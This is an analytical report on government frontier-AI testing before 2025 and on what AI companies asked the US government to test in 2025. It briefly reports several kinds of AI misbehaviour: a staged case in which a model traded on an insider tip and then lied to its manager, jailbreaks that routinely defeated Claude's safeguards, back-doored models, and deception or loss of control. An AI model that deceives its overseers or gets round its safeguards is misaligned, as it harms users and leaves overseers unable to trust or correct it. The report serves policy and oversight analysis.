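# Company arguments for limiting government AI testing to national-security risks

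## What government AI testers examined before 2025

Since late 2023, governments have run their own tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute for this work in November 2023. By the end of 2024, the two institutes had jointly tested one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI before release. In 2025, the leading AI developers told governments that such bodies should look for national-security risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, help with serious cyberattacks, and threats from hostile states. They said little or nothing about bias, wider social harm or models that act against their makers' intentions. How much change they were asking for depends on what the institutes already tested.

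Before 2025, the American institute was called the US AISI and was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The British institute, the UK AISI, was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Both have since changed their names, the American one twice.

### How a test worked

Government testers needed the developer's cooperation, because only the developer could let outsiders use an unreleased model. According to NIST's August 2024 notice, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum under which the US AISI would receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to suggest ways to make the models safer. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic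 Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. British access also depended on a promise. According to the UK AISI, eleven countries and the leading companies agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to collaborate on safety evaluations.

No US law required developers to take part in government testing. The closest requirement was in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Elizabeth Kelly, the US AISI's first director, explained in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at CSIS, a Washington think tank. Companies training models at a scale of 10^26 floating-point operations (the amount of arithmetic in a training run, and about ten times the level of most models then on sale) had to tell the government that the models existed and report the results of their own adversarial testing, but they did not have to let anyone else test the models. A different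 part of the Commerce Department from the AISI ran the scheme, and it had not finished the rules by July 2024. A developer that disliked the scope of a government test could therefore decline it, so companies' opinions about scope carried more weight than they would have under a licensing system.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes four ways the testers examined the model once they had access. They asked it questions and graded the answers. They also tested it as an agent, using software that gave it a task and some tools. The software ran each command the model proposed in a sealed-off virtual computer and returned the result, until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. Scientific experts watched the model work and judged its strengths and limits. Machine learning specialists tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model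 answer requests it would normally refuse.

The developer saw the findings first, before release, and the public saw a selection of them. UK AISI said in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it kept its methods confidential to prevent gaming and would withhold proprietary, sensitive or security-related results. It also said that it had no power to pass or fail a model, that it would not call a system "safe", and that the decision to release stayed with the company.

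### Misuse, social harm and misalignment

The same British paper has an early example of each of the three kinds of harm on which the later argument turns.

The UK AISI examined misuse, which is harm done by a person who uses a model as a tool. It worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to assess whether a language model would make it easier for a novice to carry out a cyberattack. The firm's experts split an attack into separate tasks, such as finding a weakness and getting data out, and scored the model on each against expert performance. They concluded that the model might help a novice do more, or work faster, on a limited number of tasks. The evidence was thin because it rested on expert judgement, with no comparison group of people working without a model.

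Social harm covers bias and other damage that spreads through ordinary use. In this area, the UK AISI invented profiles of teenagers and asked a model for career advice, changing only details such as the parents' occupations. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time and a career as a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The testers chose careers because a difference in earnings is a concrete effect they could quantify.

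Misalignment means that a model pursues aims or takes actions that its developers and users did not intend. Apollo Research, a British partner in the project, put a model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio and made it aware that insider trading is illegal. It then sent the model messages about looming bankruptcy and a tip about a coming merger. The model bought the shares 70% of the time, and when its manager asked whether it had known about the merger, it often lied. The UK AISI warned against using this single staged scenario to judge how often models would behave this way in real use. Such work is motivated by the fear of loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

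These examples also differ in what the testers measured. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries, while a propensity evaluation tests what it tends to do when nobody has asked for the harmful act. Cyber tests are capability evaluations. In late 2024 the two institutes gave OpenAI's o1 model ten attempts at each hacking challenge and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt worked, reasoning that a real user can try again. By that count o1 solved 45% of the American set, against 35% when the testers averaged over single attempts. The higher figure is the relevant one for judging what an attacker could do with the model. For the trading agent, the relevant figure is how often it lies, because a model that lies to its manager even one time in ten is a problem.

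The career-advice test was also a propensity test, because nobody had asked the model to favour the children of the rich. A testing body can learn a good deal about misuse from capabilities alone, but much less about bias or misalignment, so its choice of method can narrow the subjects it covers without anyone announcing it.

### What the founders asked for

On paper, Britain's remit took in all three kinds of harm. In the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers listed four early priorities:

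- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime, biological or chemical science, and disinformation
- societal impacts, including biased outputs, privacy harms, manipulation, systemic discrimination and effects on democracy
- the safety and security of the systems themselves, including how well their safeguards hold
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to attempts to intervene

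Under the last heading, the department referred to "abilities and tendencies", so it was considering both capability and propensity. It also argued that governments should work on security in particular because only they could run those evaluations, which require very sensitive knowledge. But it did not conclude that governments should test only for security risks. It argued that developers' own tests followed no common standard and that outsiders could not verify the results.

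By February 2024 the UK AISI had divided its work into misuse, societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards, and had recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead on societal impacts. It repeated an earlier academic study of stereotypes in image generators, using newer models, and found that the pictures had improved but the bias remained. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (May 2024), its first large set of published results, covered five language models under the headings of cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and safeguards, and left out societal impacts. After the o1 test at the end of the year, the institute's website still described its evaluations in those terms and mentioned "societal resilience" only as a research interest.

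The US AI Safety Institute's remit was vaguer at first. In *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce promised standards for safety, security, testing and authenticating AI-generated content, as well as test environments where researchers could "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts". Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) listed algorithmic discrimination and privacy among the subjects of the planned work.

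Eight months later, Kelly described a narrower role for her institute. She told CSIS that existing regulators had powers over the use of AI in lending or hiring, and that her institute would concentrate on the underlying frontier models. When her interviewer asked why the government needed its own testers if companies already had an incentive to be safe, she pointed to expertise in the defence, intelligence, energy and health agencies, and called addressing risks to national security and public safety "a pretty core government function". Her institute had just published draft guidance for developers on preventing deliberate misuse. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, as well as harm from synthetic images and other faked content, so "public safety" still included more than weapons.

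The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), issued on 24 October, was the fullest statement of what American government testers should examine. In it, President Biden told the Commerce Department to lead voluntary, unclassified testing of frontier models before release, and named cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy" as the risks to assess. He assigned nuclear risk to the Energy Department. He also told the testers to cover, "as appropriate", threats to civil liberties and to human and civil rights, giving as examples privacy, bias and discrimination, free speech, and the safety of people and groups.

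That instruction was stronger on national security than on rights. According to a summary of the memorandum's biology provisions by the Center for Health Security (2024), a research group, the US AISI was to pursue preliminary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days for capabilities that might threaten national security. The sentence on rights set no deadline or minimum number of models, and the words "as appropriate" left the testers free to do nothing. MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security, Bolstering AISI* reported that the president also wanted guidance from the institute on the use of AI to harass or impersonate people, but guidance is advice to developers and involves no testing of their models.

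### The joint tests of late 2024

The two institutes published their first joint test, of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released in October, on 19 November 2024. They followed it with a test of OpenAI's o1, published on 18 December (NIST, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*). The Claude test covered four domains, and the o1 test covered the same ones except safeguards. The table gives some of the main findings. The "best rival" is the highest-scoring of the other models the testers ran for comparison. Small gaps may be within the margin of error.

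| Domain | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber: 40 public hacking challenges (US) | Solved 32.5%; best rival 35% | Solved 45%; best rival 35% |
| Biology: multiple-choice research questions (US) | Mostly well below human experts; above them on DNA and protein sequences when given software tools | About level with the best rivals; better with software tools |
| AI development: improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the most that humans achieved (US) | 57%; best rival 48% | 48%; best rival 49% |
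| Safeguards: resistance to jailbreaks (US and UK) | Known jailbreaks routinely worked | Not tested |

The British testers ran their own cyber and software tests alongside these and published nothing on biology in either case. For o1, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American testers with the hacking tasks, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

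Not all of this was strictly security work. AI development had the least obvious connection to security. NIST explained that it was included because a capable model could help make other software more capable, and the British founders had listed the ability to create more powerful systems under loss of control. The testers were therefore examining one ingredient of that risk, but they treated it as a skill. In their full report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their evaluations as limited to measuring model capabilities, and neither joint exercise had a section on whether a model would deceive its operators or resist correction unprompted.

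The safeguard tests on Claude also covered harms other than weapons. The American testers took their harmful requests from a public collection that covers a broad range of harms, using three of its categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, and illegal activities. When they made the requests plainly, 98% of the replies got the lowest score for helpfulness. Under each of four jailbreaks, at least half of the replies scored four or five out of five. The British testers added questions about suicide and self-harm, fraud, and illegal sales, according to the Claude report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). These are harms to individuals and some way from national security, but they still count as misuse because each test began with a user asking for something harmful. Neither team tested whether Claude treated people unequally when they asked for something innocent.

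OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published with the model, reported the company's own evaluations of bias, hallucination and harmful content, and described research on monitoring the model's written reasoning for signs of deception. So by December 2024, for at least one major model, the two governments measured dangerous skills, while the developer examined bias and deception and reported on its own product.

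In a third joint exercise that autumn, unrelated to security, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B through standard benchmarks in mathematics, question answering and fourteen languages. This is weak evidence that the institutes' interests extended beyond security, because NIST presented the exercise as practice in running tests together, and the institutes knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new.

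### How far the work had moved towards security

The day after the Claude results came out, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a permanent body for security work chaired by the US AISI. Its first members were the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop new tests and run joint risk assessments in radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, among other fields. NIST again spoke of "public safety", but no agency for consumer protection or civil rights was a member. The stated aims were to keep America's lead in AI and to stop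 adversaries from misusing American technology.

US government testing had mostly shifted towards security before President Biden left office. The testers had staff, partner agencies and a presidential deadline for security work, but only a brief permission, half a sentence long, to work on discrimination and bias. The shift was smaller in Britain because the UK AISI had a societal-impacts team and had run its own bias tests, but its main published evaluations of 2024 also left that work out.

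This is limited evidence, because it comes from only two joint tests in two months, both run with brief access and limited resources. The UK AISI had said from the start that it would begin in areas where it had in-house expertise or expert partners, and that its agenda would grow. It also could not publish everything it found, so the public results may understate the range of its work. Kelly's argument about existing regulators implied that another part of government was watching for bias, but that is a claim about the law that needs to be checked separately.

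The Biden administration had not ruled out any subject. The American testers were still permitted to examine bias and required to examine "system autonomy", even though the first two joint tests had covered autonomy only in part and bias not at all. A request in 2025 to limit government testing to national-security risks would therefore have changed little in the testers' daily work and mainly affected the parts of their remit they had not yet used.

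## What the companies asked for in 2025

In February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) invited the public to propose measures for a national AI Action Plan, which President Trump had ordered the month before. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official page for the replies, holds 10,068 of them and describes the plan's purpose as sustaining America's "AI dominance" and sparing private companies unnecessarily burdensome requirements. For the leading AI developers, the request was a chance to tell a new administration whether the US AISI should exist and what it should test.

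Anthropic (2025) answered on 6 March. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, answered on 13 March, the same date as Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) followed a day later. The forum is an industry-supported nonprofit that develops safety and security practices for frontier models, and its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*, a trade-press roundup, summarises what Amazon, Meta and Microsoft requested separately from the forum.

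In the four full replies, the companies narrowed the scope of testing by naming only some risks. None asked the government to stop testing for bias.

| Reply | Risks to test for | Who should test | Voluntary? | Bias or social harm | Misalignment or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | National-security "uses and misuses", especially biological weapons and cyber; US and foreign models | US AISI, kept within the Commerce Department; NIST to develop the evaluations with security agencies | Compulsory if evidence of critical risk appears | No mention of bias; asks for surveys of economic effects | No tests; asks for a study of control over "highly agentic models" |
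| Lehane, for OpenAI | Cyber and CBRN, as examples; back doors and "malign influence" in foreign models | Commerce Department, perhaps through a "reimagined" US AISI | Yes, "purely" | Not among the risks to test | Not mentioned |
| Google | National security, CBRN and cyber, as examples; also undefined "major AI risks" | Commerce Department and NIST | Yes | No mention of bias; existing sector rules for AI applications | Not mentioned |
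| Frontier Model Forum | National security and public safety, mainly CBRN and advanced cyber | NIST, Energy Department laboratories and other agencies | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, as summarised by PYMNTS | No testing request in the summary | None named | Not covered | Microsoft supports laws against deepfake fraud | Not in the summary |

### The risks they named

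Anthropic wanted the government to be able to quickly assess any powerful model, whether American or foreign. The company expected dramatic advances within two to four years, particularly in areas relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The testers would also look for capabilities that could give the United States a strategic advantage. Lehane likewise proposed that officials learn about both "AI risks" and capabilities that serve the national interest.

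None of the four replies contains a closed list of risks. Lehane put "e.g." before cyber and CBRN, Google wrote "such as", Anthropic wrote "including", and the Frontier Model Forum described its own work as focused "primarily" on CBRN and advanced cyber threats. Google's reply was the broadest, because it also wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to create evaluations for "major AI risks", which it did not define. The forum referred to public safety as well as national security, and in 2024 the US AISI had used "public safety" broadly enough to include faked images. An official who wanted to study deception could therefore have found some support in these replies. But nearly all their examples concern weapons, cyberattacks or hostile states, and an official planning a work programme from them would probably start with those.

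The companies' list was also shorter than the one in President Biden's October 2024 memorandum. They repeated the memorandum's weapons and cyber risks, but in their four replies, none of them said the government should test "system autonomy" or mentioned its permission to examine bias under the memorandum.

Yet they did not ask the new administration to withdraw the memorandum. Anthropic encouraged the White House to use it when buying AI for national security, and the forum cited the "recent AI National Security Memorandums" in arguing for closer coordination between agencies. A company that wanted the passage on rights removed could easily have said so then.

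Anthropic's main example concerned a model's safeguards as well as its dangerous capabilities. Its staff had tested R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download. They judged that R1 had no capabilities of direct importance to national security, but it answered most of their questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording made the malicious intent obvious. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to check future models for the same weakness.

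Lehane went further for foreign models only, which he wanted the government to check for "back doors or malign influence". A back door is a hidden feature that makes a model behave differently in response to a particular trigger, for instance by writing insecure code for certain users. A capability evaluation would probably miss a back door, so this check is closer to a propensity evaluation, and testers could run it on American models too. Lehane justified the check by arguing that the Chinese government might force DeepSeek to manipulate its models. He did not discuss misalignment, which can arise without such interference.

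### Who would test, and whether a company could refuse

The companies disagreed more about the institution than about the risks. Anthropic asked the administration to preserve the US AISI and build on the agreements it had signed with developers. The institute's survival was in doubt. In March, Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* described it as "currently being gutted". Lehane suggested "perhaps" reimagining the institute. Google and the Frontier Model Forum supported work at NIST, its parent agency, but neither named the institute. The forum also asked for test facilities at the Energy Department's Sandia National Laboratories and for cooperation with the UK AISI.

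Anthropic's plan was the most detailed on resources. NIST would develop the evaluations with the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and the developers, and would write a protocol for applying them systematically. The government would need classified computing facilities to run the tests and a team with both technical AI skills and knowledge of national security.

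In Lehane's plan, the Commerce Department would be a "front door" for companies to reach experts across the government. Agencies would set up test environments on their own secure premises. Companies could refuse to take part without penalty, but only those that took part would receive classified intelligence about threats, protection for the information they shared, an easier route to government contracts and relief from some state laws. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* quotes an Axios interview in which Lehane said the institute could test models in exchange for that legal protection.

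The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, proposed emergency exercises in which developers would respond to simulated AI-driven threats, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal that compared many of the replies. The group wanted the government to make this kind of cooperation a condition of federal contracts and grants. OpenAI, by contrast, would have treated a contract as a reward for cooperating, so a company that already sold to the government would have had much less pressure to take part.

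Of the four replies, only Anthropic's discussed mandatory testing. It wrote that developers "should be required" to test their systems if there was evidence that AI posed critical national-security risks. Anthropic did not say that a government body would run the tests or be able to block a release. The requirement would cover only national-security risks, so developers would have no new duty to test for discrimination or deception. Anthropic also set no threshold for the evidence. It argued that the government first had to build the capacity to gather and weigh it.

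Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its newest model, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. Its staff had found this in internal tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the American and British institutes. Even so, Anthropic did not argue that it was time to make testing compulsory. It cited its own earlier essay, *The case for targeted regulation*, for the idea of a requirement, so the idea predated its submission to the Trump administration. Transformer wrote that Anthropic had asked for steps to reduce the risks, "though nothing particularly stringent".

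Google wanted evaluations to be voluntary and wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of underlying models. It proposed that developers of models with capabilities critical to national security work with their home governments on "narrowly targeted" assessments. Under this approach, which Google called "test once, run everywhere", other governments would accept the results and let the models into their markets without further government evaluations.

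This proposal could narrow testing more than anything Google asked for within the United States. If the American assessment covered only CBRN and cyber risks, a foreign government that accepted it in place of its own evaluation could no longer require a test for bias or loss of control before the model went on sale. The effect would depend on how broadly the agreements were written, and Google may have had only duplicate security tests in mind. The UK AISI could also have kept running voluntary tests, since companies did not need them to sell models in Britain.

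The companies also differed on how much outsiders should learn. Lehane asked for strong protection for any information companies shared with the government. Google opposed compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or help people get round a model's safeguards. It preferred model cards, the reports developers publish about their own models. Anthropic wanted the administration to encourage companies to share more about how they developed and tested models, and to move towards a common standard. If government testers examined only security risks, the public would depend largely on model cards and similar company reports for information about bias, as it had with OpenAI's o1.

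### Silence about bias and loss of control

Some social harms appear in the replies, but not as something the government should test models for. Anthropic asked the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to its surveys of businesses and of how Americans use their time, and asked the White House to examine how AI might change the tax base. These measures would track effects on jobs and the economy, which a test of a single model could not show.

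Google wanted rules for particular applications of AI to build on each sector's existing rules. It supported watermarks and other ways of labelling AI-generated media, but warned that a determined person could remove them. It also recommended keeping the existing guidelines on how government agencies use AI in national security, including those for uses with a high impact on people. Google therefore supported some protections against social harm, but wanted sector regulators, standards bodies and the agencies that use AI to be responsible for them.

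Lehane complained that DeepSeek's models were more willing than others to give instructions for identity fraud and intellectual property theft. He used this as an argument against Chinese AI but did not include fraud among the risks American testers should examine. One of his principles of democratic AI was that governments should not use it to control their citizens, but he proposed no test for this either.

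Anthropic made the request that came closest to addressing loss of control. It asked the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence to study what security requirements might become appropriate to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. "Control" here could mean people's ability to direct and stop such a model, or a company's ability to keep it out of other hands. The request comes at the end of a list of measures against theft and spying, which suggests the second meaning. But Anthropic named control separately from security and singled out agentic models, which would be odd if it were worried only about theft. Under either meaning, it asked for a study of future requirements, not a test of whether a model would resist correction.

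Platformer counted the word "safety" in the companies' replies to measure how little they said about it. It found the word once each in the replies from OpenAI and Google, never in Meta's, and in Anthropic's only as part of the institute's name. The count for OpenAI is too low, because Lehane used the word three times, once in the institute's name and twice when discussing standards bodies and regulators abroad. None of those uses describes a danger from a model, so the correction does not weaken Platformer's point. But word counts are a crude measure, because Anthropic discussed biological weapons at some length without using the word "safety" in that discussion.

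Other organisations that answered the same request raised the missing subjects. According to Just Security, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, wanted NIST's standards to address privacy harms, discrimination and systems that do not work, as well as weapons. It also wanted NIST to measure fairness. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wanted the US AISI to develop tests of a model's "capacity for deception", its resistance to jailbreaks and its usefulness for CBRN weapons. It also wanted the Department of Homeland Security to work with AI companies to prepare for emergencies, including loss of control.

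The Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, proposed that American and Chinese experts discuss models that deceive people, try to copy themselves or evade human control. It described these subjects as narrower and less politically contentious than disinformation or human rights. If the same is true in American politics, the companies could have raised loss of control with less political controversy than bias. The comparison is imperfect because the think tank was writing about diplomacy, not asking the White House for relief from state laws. Still, the OSTP request does not explain the companies' silence, since it left people free to write about deception and discrimination.

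The Institute for Progress, a think tank rather than an AI company, explicitly asked for a narrower remit, recommending that the government "reform AISI to focus on national security risks" (IFP, 2025). It wanted AISI to examine American and foreign models, predict their effects on national security and advise on policies such as export controls. It feared that without a clear instruction from the White House, AISI's work would be closer to general guidance such as NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

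IFP did not mention bias, but its proposal would have left less room for work on bias, because it wanted the institute to move away from the framework that the Center for Democracy & Technology hoped to extend to discrimination. IFP also noted that current systems behave unexpectedly in new settings, and proposed prizes and defence funding for research into how models reach their decisions. It saw this unexpected behaviour as a research problem and did not make it part of the institute's testing mission.

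The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, asked the administration to "preserve but refocus" the US AISI, according to Just Security. It wanted the institute to provide foundational standards and keep databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. That would have changed the institute's priorities without limiting it to national security.

Two other business replies mentioned bias or discrimination. According to PYMNTS, Uber argued that existing rules on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection already covered most AI risks. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted the government to release more of its data, partly to help reduce bias in AI models. Neither reply opposed government bias tests, but both show that a business could mention the subject to this administration.

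Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum did not mention bias testing, though another of the more than 10,000 replies may have contained an outright request to end it. Making that request would have committed the four to a position against such tests. Leaving the subject out let the administration decide, and gave officials who wanted broader testing little industry support to cite.

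### Amazon, Meta and Microsoft

The other three companies' individual requests were mostly about other matters. According to PYMNTS's summary, Amazon wanted faster approval of nuclear power and transmission projects, more training in AI and common international standards. Meta wanted the government to leave alone open models, which anyone can download and modify, and to declare training on public data fair use under copyright law. Microsoft wanted more electricity, access to publicly funded data and laws against deepfake fraud.

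PYMNTS lists only four points for each company, so it could have left out a request about testing. It omits at least one relevant point from Microsoft's reply, a request for support for NIST, which Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) reports based on a summary of the filing. That request is much less specific than a position on what NIST should test.

All three companies belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and its reply is the best evidence of what testing they were prepared to support. They were willing to accept voluntary government evaluations of CBRN and cyber risks, before and after release. The reply isn't evidence that they opposed broader testing, because a reply on behalf of six competitors tends to include only what all six accept.

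### Whether the scope had shrunk

Microsoft (2024) had described a broader set of risks in February 2024, when it answered a request from NIST about the agency's duties under President Biden's executive order on AI. It put fairness first among its principles for responsible AI and said it checked whether its systems performed better for some users than for others. It also pointed to DecodingTrust, a set of tests its researchers had helped develop to measure toxicity, fairness and resistance to adversarial prompts in language models.

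Microsoft wanted NIST to help improve the measurement of AI risks in general. It argued that researchers had no widely recognised way to prove that a test measured what it was meant to. It also thought testers focused too much on models alone and not enough on the finished systems people use. One of its examples compared a system that summarises sales records with one that summarises emails. Both might mishandle a request about a restricted topic, but no single question would make sense for both, so a tester could not reuse the same questions.

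This is a serious difficulty for government bias tests on frontier models, because a model may treat people fairly in a general test but unfairly once a company has built it into a hiring tool. Microsoft still recommended that NIST use its technical expertise and its power to bring people together to develop better measures for such harms.

Microsoft described the purpose of testing more narrowly when it signed agreements with the American and British institutes, both of which had been renamed by then. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, the company said that the work would include testing its frontier models, assessing safeguards and helping to reduce "national security and large-scale public safety risks". But the two documents had different purposes. In 2024 NIST had asked about AI risk management in general, while the later announcement described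 particular agreements with two testing bodies. Microsoft may have kept measuring fairness in its own products throughout.

Meta's central argument changed less. It wanted much the same policy in 2025 as in 2024, but put more emphasis on the rivalry with China. In comments to a Commerce Department agency in March 2024, Meta (2024) argued that open models could help close inequality gaps and would make American technology the standard on which developers around the world built. In its 2025 reply, quoted by Platformer, Meta warned that restricting exports of open models would let Chinese companies set that standard instead.

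OpenAI's December 2024 report on o1 covered both bias and deception. Three months later, Lehane did not ask the government to check for either. When critics attacked his reply, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon suggested that the company was "crafting their communication to the audience", according to Transformer. Roon was not speaking for OpenAI, but the explanation fits the record, because the company was still studying bias and deception when it left them out of its request to the White House.

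## Why companies said governments should test for weapons and cyber threats

The companies' replies to the White House consist mostly of requests, and none explains at length why government testers should concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks. But in what they published in the spring of 2025, the companies repeatedly argued that governments know things about weapons that developers do not, and that testers with little time should look for severe harms that a test can measure.

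### Knowledge that only governments have

The Frontier Model Forum put the argument from knowledge into one sentence: the US government has expertise and intelligence on CBRN and related security issues "that does not exist outside of government". Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. To tell whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know what would actually help.
2. For some weapons, only governments have that knowledge, and they keep much of it secret.
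3. Developers therefore cannot judge these risks by themselves.
4. So government experts should take part in testing models for them.

Developers also have knowledge that governments lack. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies, while the private sector lacked expertise in national security. IFP wrote that competition leads companies to keep much of what they know about their models secret, and that officials get only infrequent, sanitised briefings. If both accounts are right, neither a company nor an agency can run a good weapons test alone. That is a stronger argument for joint testing than the government's expertise by itself.

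### The nuclear classifier

Nuclear weapons are the best case for this argument because so much of the relevant knowledge is secret. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it had built a nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile. The classifier is a program that flags conversations with Claude that may be about developing a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) compared it to an email spam filter.

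The work began with a year of red-teaming, in which NNSA staff, working in a secure environment, tried to make Claude produce dangerous material. They then drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic, whose staff used it to build the classifier.

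The NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented data. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the classifier's labels against the correct ones. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

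In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. About three-quarters of the prompts must have been weapons queries, because missing 5.2% of them produced an overall error rate of 3.8%. A set of 300 prompts would then include only about 80 harmless ones, and a classifier that flagged none of those 80 could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

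A classifier's false-positive rate matters because almost all real conversations are harmless. If 10 of every 10,000 conversations about nuclear topics were worrying, a classifier that caught nine or ten of them and wrongly flagged just 1% of the rest would raise about 100 false alarms.

Anthropic saw false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught some alarming prompts, though the example Anthropic gave came from its own red team, whose members did not know the classifier was running. Anthropic gave no error rates for real traffic.

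Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, doubts that any of this was needed. *Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025), a WIRED article, reported her criticism, and the AI Now Institute, the research group where she is chief AI scientist, summarises it. She considers Anthropic's promise that Claude will not help anyone build a nuclear weapon a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier serves no purpose.

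Khlaaf may be right about Claude, but an outsider cannot easily tell. A model trained on public material might still combine scattered facts into something the government keeps secret, and only someone who knows the secret would recognise it. Somebody with a security clearance therefore had to do the testing, and the NNSA's staff were able to. Anthropic's announcement does not say what they found, so the public cannot judge whether the risk was real. Khlaaf's objection is a good reason to publish more of the findings.

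The nuclear case gives weaker support to the idea that government staff must run every such test. Once the NNSA had put its indicators in a form it could share, Anthropic did most of the remaining work and planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. In its reply to the White House, Anthropic had also asked the government to speed up security clearances for industry staff and set up classified channels to the AI companies. Both measures would give companies access to government knowledge. The Belfer Center, a Harvard research centre, has proposed another approach for biology, in which the government would define the safety outcomes and license private auditors to enforce them.

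The argument also doesn't exclude other tests. To conclude that governments should test only for weapons risks, a company would also have to claim that governments should test only where they know something nobody else does. None of the four full replies contains that claim, and there are other good reasons for public testing. One is that outsiders cannot verify developers' own results, as British ministers pointed out. This applies to results on bias as much as to results on weapons.

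The US government also had relevant experience outside security. In CDT's *Civil Society Letter to Secretary Raimondo* (2024), civil-rights, labour and consumer organisations reminded the Commerce Secretary that NIST had helped shape standards on discrimination by algorithms. They wanted NIST to keep "the entire range of algorithmic harms" in view. A public body can do useful work on bias even if, like NIST's, its knowledge of the subject is neither secret nor unique.

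### Why the argument is weaker for cyber

The forum's sentence mentions CBRN explicitly but includes cyber only under "related national security issues". Much of the world's expertise in computer security is commercial, and a developer can buy most of it. The UK AISI relied on a private firm for its early cyber test, and the American testers used public hacking challenges.

Developers also see attacks that the government does not, because attackers use the developers' products. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the company's third report on misuse since March 2025. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic's researchers found spyware vendors, "politically motivated individuals" and state-sponsored propaganda groups misusing its models. The researchers concluded that elaborate cyberattacks no longer required sophisticated skills. This evidence came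 from the company's own service, so a government tester who tried a model before release would not have had it.

Governments do have some cyber knowledge of their own. Intelligence agencies track how hostile states attack, and the National Security Agency helped with the hacking tasks for o1. According to IFP, outsiders could not determine, for example, whether AI systems already running on the government's classified networks have weaknesses an attacker could exploit. The argument therefore holds nearly as well for state attacks and classified systems as it does for nuclear weapons, but it mostly doesn't hold for ordinary hacking.

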